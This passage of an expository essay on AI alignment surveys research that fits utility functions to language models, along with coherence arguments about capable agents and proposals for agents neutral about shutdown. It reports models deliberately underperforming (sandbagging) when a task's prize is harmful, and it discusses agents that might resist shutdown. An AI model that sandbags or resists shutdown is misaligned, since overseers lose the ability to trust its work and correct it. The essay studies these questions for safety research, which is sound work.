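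Preferences also change, and AI systems can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead.

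*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant. Such standards can settle cases that preference learning can't. If a savings assistant had a rule to lock money away only when the customer asks it to in advance, it could serve the woman with the $100 without deciding whether her plan or her later choice was the mistake.

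The best reply is that such standards still depend on human judgement. Someone has to find out which rules people would accept, and whether a particular answer is what a good assistant would say. Judges will disagree, and the wording of a question will influence them. Developers who train a model on these judgements will need an error model and a way to combine the judgements, so the problems with Borda count and hidden context will return.

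Standards also leave many choices open. An assistant can't work out from a rule to respect a traveller's wishes whether she would take Bangkok for certain over a gamble on Cardiff, but it can from her utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that utility functions are useful because they are compact. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an ethics institute in Munich, likewise says preference-based methods are useful because they let developers put numbers on options and connect them to more abstract ideals.

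This reply makes a good case for keeping preference models as a source of information, but it doesn't answer the worry about AI systems that change what people want. A more accurate model of someone's preferences gives a machine no reason to avoid changing them, so a rule has to forbid it. The two approaches can be combined, but they can also conflict. If the smoker asks her assistant to order cigarettes, a machine that maximises its best estimate of what she wants may refuse. A good assistant would probably remind her that she hoped to quit, and then place the order.

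## Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's choices with much the same statistical methods that developers use on human judges. Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions without fatigue and carry no memory between conversations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to 23 models and concluded that value systems had emerged in them. Later experiments confirmed that the fitted functions predict a model's answers to preference questions very well, but they predict much less about what the model does on other tasks.

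### A mean and a spread for each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each state.

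They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. For each outcome o, the utility follows a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between two independent bell curves is itself a bell curve, which gives the choice formula

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

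where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) produces a value below z.

Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The expression in brackets is then 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, the expression falls to 0.5 and the percentage to 69. The Bradley–Terry formula is similar but assumes the same amount of noise for every outcome.

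There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, favouring those whose outcomes had similar mean utilities or had appeared in few questions. To test the fit, they checked its predictions on pairs they had left out.

Unlike the action-matching function, these utilities can fail to fit a language model's preferences. Each outcome's utility has the same mean and spread whatever the alternative is, so the utilities would fit a model with circular preferences badly.

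### Coherence in larger models

The more capable models gave more coherent answers. Mazeika and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. The larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities more accurately predicted their choices on comparisons left out of the fitting.

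Mazeika and colleagues also offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This held even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates. The result is impressive because the sizes of the utilities come from how often a model switches its choice between two outcomes, and nothing in the method forces them to match its choices between gambles.

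When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, its answers fitted the kind of curve that described the choices of the woman with the $100. This kind of curve fitted better as models became more capable. Like the woman, such a model may reverse its choices as a payment gets closer, even if it has almost no circular preferences on any one day.

These results support using a utility function to predict further answers to the same kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. A simple formula applied to a large model's internal activity could also recover the utilities almost as well as its choices could. This shows that the internal activity contains information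 about the utilities, but not that the model uses this information when it acts.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known findings in *Utility Engineering* are about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of people. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

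A large exchange rate can reflect a strong preference between nationalities, or a weak one combined with little sensitivity to the number of people who live. Suppose a is the same for both groups, and b is 0.46 higher for the Japanese. If a is 0.2, the exchange rate is exp(0.46 ÷ 0.2), or about ten to one. If a is 1, it is exp(0.46), or about 1.6 to one. Nationality changes the utility by the same amount in both cases, but the number of people who live affects it much less in the first. With variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 68 per cent of the time in either case.

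A developer could still use these rates to look for biases that a direct question would miss. But the rates come from forced choices between imaginary events, so the developer would need to check whether the same bias appears in the model's ordinary work.

### Does the format of the question decide the answer?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and its smaller version depend on how the questions are presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is evidence against the common objection that a language model's answers depend too much on the question's format to reveal a preference.

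The order of the options mattered more. On pairs where it had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always picks A counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They argue that when a model has to choose, always picking the same letter indicates indifference. In support, they found that averaging made the utilities predict held-out choices better.

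This evidence isn't decisive, because averaging would also improve the fit if the models were simply biased towards one letter. An even split also doesn't show whether a model is indifferent between the outcomes or unable to compare them. We could try to find out by making one option slightly better, say by adding $10. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option, while one that can't compare the two may still have no preference.

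Rewording a forced choice is also a mild test, since the model still faces the same kind of question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work that changed the format more. Rozen and colleagues found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them, and Gu and colleagues found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those they reveal in particular situations.

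### Choices under risk

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) using the formula for noisy rationality. It gives every possible next token a score and picks one by that formula, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) note that the scores can therefore be read as utilities, and prove that the match is exact. On its own, this reading is as uninformative as the action-matching function, because the scores can change with every prompt. It becomes informative only if a few fixed numbers explain the scores across many prompts.

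To look for such numbers, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each had an expected return of μ per cent and a standard deviation of σ per cent, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

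These differences are large enough to change which portfolio a customer gets. For example, a cautious portfolio might have a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a bold one a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 30. The bold one adds 7 to the return and 919 to the bracketed term, so it has the higher utility if β is below 7 ÷ 919, or about 0.0076. Given each model's estimated β and noise level, Qwen 3 (8B) would be expected to choose the bold portfolio about 78 per cent of the time, and Ministral 3 about 42 per cent.

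The models reliably chose a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk over the alternative. Buchanan and Foster also tested trios of portfolios for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and found none in 86 to 100 per cent of trios, depending on the model. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models chose almost entirely by position, which costs the customer nothing. A more serious problem is that adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two. The models usually still preferred the same one, but their preference could reverse when the choice was close.

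A model's attitude to risk may also depend on whether it reasons before answering. When Tak and colleagues let a small Qwen 3 model reason first, it gambled almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount, which suggests it was risk-neutral. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. The prompt can matter even more, since the model never gambled after they told it to feel mild fear.

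Developers can, however, choose a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to match target values of β, then estimated β from its answers about portfolios not used in training. With a target of 0.0045, the estimate was 0.00456, and with a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001, it was 0.000087. An investment firm could use this method to train an AI adviser to match a client's tolerance for risk, then check the result. It wouldn't have to infer the adviser's utility function, because it would have chosen that function itself. The firm would still need to test the adviser on longer tasks, since these estimates come only from one-letter answers about portfolios.

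### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model prefers an outcome, we might expect it to put more effort into a task when good work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had. Some outcomes involved saving a certain number of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. Others were government policies.

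The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome. Saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. The study also found the troubling comparisons between groups. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post that presents the study, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

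Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt were identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without being shown the outcomes, and either picked the better entry by majority vote or declared a tie.

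More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the rest, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | First entry's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
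| Outcome the model ranks high | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Hospital, plus a plea for maximum effort | Hospital only | 76.8% |
| Hospital, plus "you are world-class" | Hospital, plus "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Asking the models for effort produced reliably better entries in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred outcome did so in none. Asking for effort also made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, compared with about two words for a preferred outcome. The null result for preferred outcomes therefore can't be explained simply by the models already doing their best or by the judges failing to recognise better work.

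For the harmful condition, Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. They removed outright refusals and compared the remaining entries with ones written for a competition with no prize. The entries from the harmful condition were worse, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 29.9 per cent of their comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse than one can. The result also shows that the models processed the prompt's description of the prize.

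It is less clear why harmful outcomes had an effect when low-ranked ones didn't. Most of the low-ranked outcomes were still mildly good, such as saving one person, but the models strongly disfavoured some of the policies, including a total ban on abortion. A plausible explanation is that safety training makes models reluctant to help with recognisable harms, and that this reluctance has little to do with how they rank outcomes in general.

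The incentive doesn't seem to have been too weak, because larger gaps in utility didn't steadily improve the results, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either. The models may still not have taken the prize seriously. One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* said it is hard to convince a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The commenter was told in reply that this is indeed difficult, because the models could infer from an obvious cue how the experimenters wanted them to behave.

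An agent that maximised the fitted utilities should have written better entries for the outcomes it ranked higher, since it could write better when asked. We could still model it as a maximiser by adding a high value for following instructions and a slight aversion to effort. But the predictions would then depend almost entirely on those additions rather than on the ranking of outcomes. The fitted utilities predict the language model's choices between outcomes, but this experiment doesn't support the further claim that they describe what it wants.

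The quality of a model's work didn't depend on which nationality or religion stood to benefit, which is reassuring for developers. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, and they accept that preferences might drive behaviour in other settings. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a troubling exchange rate as evidence of a plan, or this null result as evidence that a model has no goals.

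### Where preferences do show up

Preferences have a clearer effect on the advice models give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models on 72 possible recipients of a donation. They ranked the recipients by each model's choices between pairs and compared this ranking with the model's behaviour in separate conversations. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

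| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The prompt's wording partly explains the first result. "Which should I support?" is close to "Which do you prefer?", and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. But nobody told the models to use their own preferences, and a user who asks for advice may not realise that the models do so. The refusals are more informative, because a model could have declined to advise on every pair equally often.

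Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks in which the models acted as agents. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that a model's ranking affects its recommendations much more than its performance. Developers could use fitted utilities to predict where a chatbot's advice will be slanted, and then test that advice.

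The preferences inferred from a language model's choices can depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off questions with preferences inferred from how models play strategic games. The estimates from one-off questions put more weight on the partner's payoff and the environment than the estimates from the games did. Using the one-off estimates to predict play in the games would therefore overstate the models' generosity.

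It may therefore be safer to fit a utility function to the decisions a developer cares about. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, separately, how likely a disease was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the decisions. Smolin and Wilder had tested models' beliefs, whereas this method takes the beliefs as given and estimates the payoffs.

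Suppose a model acts as if the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule the disease out when p is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. If it rules the disease out in patients who have a 20 per cent chance of it, it is giving missed diseases too little weight by this standard.

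Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with fitted costs of this kind. These costs also described the decisions much better than the costs the models reported when asked. All four models had trouble reporting their costs accurately and adopting different costs specified in the prompt. A hospital that wants a model to treat a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore check a sample of the model's decisions rather than rely on the prompt or the model's own report. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the model "really" cares about missed diseases, because it already knows which costs the decisions should reflect.

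### Estimating what someone else would pay

Developers also ask language models to estimate other people's preferences. A travel assistant might read a customer's description of what she likes, ask a model how much she would pay for various rooms, and recommend the best deal. The resulting utility function is supposed to describe the customer's preferences, not the model's.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single utility function, measured in dollars, could fit such estimates. They assumed that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, but let each item have any value. They then asked six models for the most that the described person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

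Suppose the model estimates that a customer would pay up to $300 for room X and up to $350 for room Y. If X costs $200 and Y costs $220, she would gain $100 from X and $130 from Y, so she would prefer Y unless its price rose by $30 or more. But suppose that when the model compares the two offers directly, its estimate is that Y would have to be $10 cheaper to match X. The first two estimates favour Y and the third favours X, so no utility function of this kind fits all three.

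Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation can't explain much of the disagreement. They found the best-fitting function and measured its average error as a share of the listed prices. Depending on the model, this error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so we can't conclude that hotels are inherently harder. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

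A developer could run the same check before building such an assistant, and choose a model and a type of question that give more consistent answers. But even perfectly consistent answers can be inaccurate, because they may describe somebody else's preferences. Ford and colleagues collected no data from real customers, so they can't tell which type of question gives answers closer to what people want, or whether people would be more consistent than the models.

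The inconsistency matters more when the offers are close in value. GPT-5.5's typical error was about $15 for flights and $106 for hotels. An assistant could probably identify which of two flights is worth $100 more to the customer, but it would do better to ask her when choosing between two hotel rooms with the same gap.

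## Whether capable agents come to maximise expected utility

More capable language models give more coherent answers to questions about their preferences. An older argument predicts something similar for capable agents of every kind:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid sure losses of this kind.
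3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits Steve Omohundro with first suggesting this argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing it in 2015. If the argument works, we can predict something about AI systems that nobody has built yet, for example that a system with the wrong goal might resist being switched off.

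The conclusion that capable agents come to maximise expected utility is informative only if we say which outcomes the utility function covers. Otherwise, we can fit a utility function to any agent that follows a definite rule, by assigning the highest utility to whatever action the rule picks. Below, the outcomes are ordinary things such as fruit, holidays and money.

### Losing money in a circle

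Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry. The agent starts with an apple and will always pay one cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Banana | 1 cent |
| 2 | Banana | Cherry | 2 cents |
| 3 | Cherry | Apple | 3 cents |

The agent now has the apple it started with and three cents less. After a hundred rounds, it will have lost $3.

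An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple trap. Suppose it knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. It would accept the third offer if it got that far, so if it accepts the second it will end up with an apple and three cents less. It prefers to refuse the second offer and keep the banana, having lost only one cent. So it makes only the first trade, paying a cent for a fruit it likes better. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed more elaborate series of trades to catch agents that know every offer in advance.

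Circular preferences are only one way to fail to maximise expected utility. To establish the first premise, we would need to show that an agent faces a sure loss if it breaks any one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Bales points out that nobody has shown this for continuity. Consider an agent that always pays a cent to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or one in a billion. This breaks continuity and may seem excessive. But the agent gets a lower risk for its cent, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

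Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such behaviour. A system that gives infinite weight to infinite suffering would accept any finite loss to make it less likely. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. We could still assume continuity because it simplifies the model, but the argument has not proved it.

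### Two holidays that an agent can't rank

Completeness is a bigger problem for the first premise. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports the premise, even though writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" for over a decade. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover losses or what happens to an agent that breaks its conditions. Other results do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The "complete class theorem" shows that policies which no other policy beats in every respect maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

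The remaining arguments rely on particular series of trades, like the one with the fruit. Suppose a traveller can't rank a week in Rome against a week in Oslo. She prefers Rome with $10 of spending money to Rome without it, but she still can't rank Rome with the $10 against Oslo. She has a ticket to Rome and the $10. A trader offers to swap both for a ticket to Oslo, and then to swap that for a ticket to Rome without the $10. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up $10 worse off.

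Unlike the fruit trader, whose preferences push it into each trade, the traveller can refuse. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up Rome with the $10, she refuses Rome without it and goes to Oslo. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she didn't prefer Rome without the $10 to Oslo.

Thornley shows that the policy protects an agent from every trap of this sort. The policy also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. An agent without this knowledge could still lose out, but we can then blame its ignorance rather than the gap in its preferences.

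The traveller must remember what she has turned down, because her choice between Oslo and plain Rome depends on it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the two holidays are the same whatever she did before. Thornley replies that this doesn't matter for predicting AI. We want to know whether a capable machine could follow such a policy, and it clearly could.

In a note, Bales gives a different reply. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an AI system's behaviour, not how it decides. The traveller's case partly shows why. Once she has swapped Rome with $10 for Oslo and refused plain Rome, her choices fit a utility function that ranks Oslo first. But on another day she might keep Rome with the $10, or start with Oslo and swap it for plain Rome. No single utility function fits all these choices if it gives different values to Rome with and without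 the $10.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply to an agent like the traveller.

### Committees and long-range goals

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has suggested thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Suppose a committee has two members who both like money, but one prefers Rome and the other prefers Oslo. The committee won't swap Rome with $10 for Oslo, because the first member would object, and it won't make the reverse trade, because the second would. No series of trades can make this committee lose $10 and get nothing in return, since every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

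Wentworth later argued that such committees might not last, which also serves as a reply to Thornley. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. The first would give one member 10 points of utility and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. Under the veto rule, the committee would refuse either offer. But if the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points. With enough agreements like this, the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its preferences become complete.

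This gives some agents a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. But the members must foresee the offers and be able to commit in advance, because whichever member loses will want to back out. The argument also assumes that the agent's competing concerns can be treated as members that gain and lose, which is less obvious for someone who can't compare two cities.

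Wentworth's 2024 post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does not use trades. It considers an agent that moves between states over several steps, with no element of chance, and assumes that only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can go to any room at any time, only its location at midnight matters, and it always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot stays there too if it starts there. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

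The theorem generalises this example. If a policy chooses one final state over another from one starting point and does the reverse from a different starting point, any utility function that fits the policy must give both states the same value. If a chain of such reversals links all the final states, the policy fits only utility functions that give them all the same value. Otherwise, it also fits one that gives at least two of them different values.

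Wentworth infers that a system which steers events far in the future must approximately maximise a utility function over those events. This is a good answer to the complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because here the function can't depend on what the agent does along the way. The proof doesn't cover uncertainty about the current state, which nearly every real agent faces.

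However, failing Wentworth's test is different from suffering a loss. Suppose the travel committee starts with one of the three holidays and receives a single offer.

| Holds | Offer | Committee's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rome with $10 | Oslo | Keeps Rome with $10 |
| Oslo | Rome with $10 | Keeps Oslo |
| Plain Rome | Oslo | Keeps plain Rome |
| Oslo | Plain Rome | Keeps Oslo |
| Plain Rome | Rome with $10 | Takes the $10 |

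The behaviour in the first four rows can be optimal only if all three holidays have the same value. Yet the committee always takes the $10 when it can, and never gives up anything for nothing. So the theorem identifies the policies that maximise a utility function over final outcomes, but an agent can care about distant outcomes and waste nothing without following one of those policies.

A commenter on the post made the related objection that training an AI system to be useful will give it many preferences about things people care about, but many partial rankings of those things don't amount to single-mindedly maximising any of them.

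### Would a capable agent avoid every sure loss?

The second premise could fail even if the first were true. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will abandon the less competent ones. Bales thinks this will put pressure on systems to avoid sure losses but won't eliminate all of them, because immunity to sure losses has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they look.

Organisations can succeed without maximising expected utility. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. If circular preferences were a serious handicap, we would expect boards to have found another way to decide.

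An agent also loses nothing from a flaw that nobody exploits. To profit from the fruit trader, someone has to know its preferences, have the right fruit and want its money. This fits the earlier finding that more than 100 studies of inconsistent choice contained no evidence of people losing money in this way. Someone could also exploit an AI system with consistent preferences by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it to spot fraud than by removing every circular preference.

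Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. If an agent describes the world by 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it can't work out the expected utility of an action by checking each one. It could use a cruder description or an approximation, but either would leave some inconsistencies.

Bales argues that an inconsistent AI system that designs its successor may have reason not to make the successor consistent. Suppose the fruit trader builds an agent with consistent preferences, which ranks cherries first, then bananas, then apples. The new agent will pay to swap an apple for a cherry. But the fruit trader prefers apples to cherries, so it would see its successor as paying for a worse outcome.

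Some of these points are only suggestive. A board is a group of people with different interests, and a machine might face far more trades. Bales accepts a weaker premise, that development pushes AI systems towards avoiding sure losses, especially in situations they often face where exploitation is a real danger.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a conclusion of about this strength. Shah had objected that the twitching robot already counts as a maximiser, so we can't use coherence arguments to predict how an agent will behave. Grace replies that an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function may still have conflicting preferences inside it, and that these conflicts give someone a reason to change the agent.

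In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that justified the upgrade. An action-matching function gives this sequence the top score. But if the program has one preference for saving money and another for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards.

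Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The agent might notice the problem and revise its preferences. Its developers might fix it, or choose a training method that produces fewer such problems. Or more consistent agents might outcompete it.

If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, Grace expects it to settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to come to want one particular sequence of red and blue balls for its own sake. With a consistent value, it would waste less and so pursue balls more effectively. Pressure towards coherence would therefore usually make agents more goal-directed in an everyday sense that Grace takes from Shah, meaning that they behave similarly across situations and gather resources.

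Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't stopped people from making the Allais choices, though software can change much faster. The pressure probably also varies with the kind of inconsistency. A developer who sees an assistant overpay for gyms will fix the problem. But if an assistant can't rank Rome against Oslo and remembers what it has turned down, it wastes nothing, so its developer has much less reason to interfere. If so, capable agents may lose their circular preferences long before their incomplete ones.

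### Do errors become more consistent as models improve?

Hägele and colleagues studied whether more capable AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, where error = bias² + variance. For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two models each have two possible answers, which they give equally often.

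| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 11 or 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Larger | 9 or 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The larger model's answers are much better and no more scattered, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because most of the bias is gone.

Hägele and colleagues found something like this in one of the experiments, where they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably.

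Existing models' errors became less consistent as the work got longer, although longer attempts at a question were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger models' errors were more consistent only on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors tended to be less consistent than those of the smaller ones, but this trend was noisy.

Averaging E answers from OpenAI's model o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. Averaging four answers from the larger model in the table would reduce its variance from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. An agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

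Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems that developers train towards the wrong goal, where bias could come to dominate as the models improve. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper switches between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

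The first objection matters here because error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the sense of the utility theorems. The fruit trader makes the same circular choices every time, so its behaviour has no variance. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between two answers may pick either, so its behaviour can vary a lot. The study therefore doesn't test whether capable agents avoid sure losses. It provides some evidence against assuming that a more capable model will pursue any goal more steadily over a long task, though the leading models it tested date from 2025. This is compatible with the trend in stated preferences, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically.

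### An agent with no preference about when it shuts down

If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, developers could use gaps in those preferences to make the agents safer. Thornley proposes to do this for the *shutdown problem*, the problem of designing a useful agent that neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown.

Complete preferences make it difficult to keep an agent neutral about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent is indifferent between earning $100 and shutting down today, and earning $150 and shutting down tomorrow. If its preferences are complete and transitive, an extra dollar tomorrow makes it prefer the later shutdown, which gives it a reason to resist shutting down today. If the extra dollar is offered today instead, it has a reason to shut itself down. The agent is neutral only when the two options are exactly balanced, which will rarely happen.

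Thornley would instead train agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent prefers $150 to $100 if it will be shut down tomorrow either way, but it has no preference between a trajectory that ends today and one that ends tomorrow, however much money each brings. In Thornley's usage, an agent has no preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

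Real agents can rarely choose exactly when they shut down. They can only change the odds, and resisting shutdown usually uses up time or resources. Someone with no preference between two raffle prizes wouldn't pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley argues that competent agents will follow the same principle, and proves that a POST agent that does so will never give up anything to change the odds of shutting down at different times. If he is right about competent agents, a competent POST agent wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown when resisting uses up time or resources.

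A test question in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. A model has to write a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its time making a late shutdown more likely.

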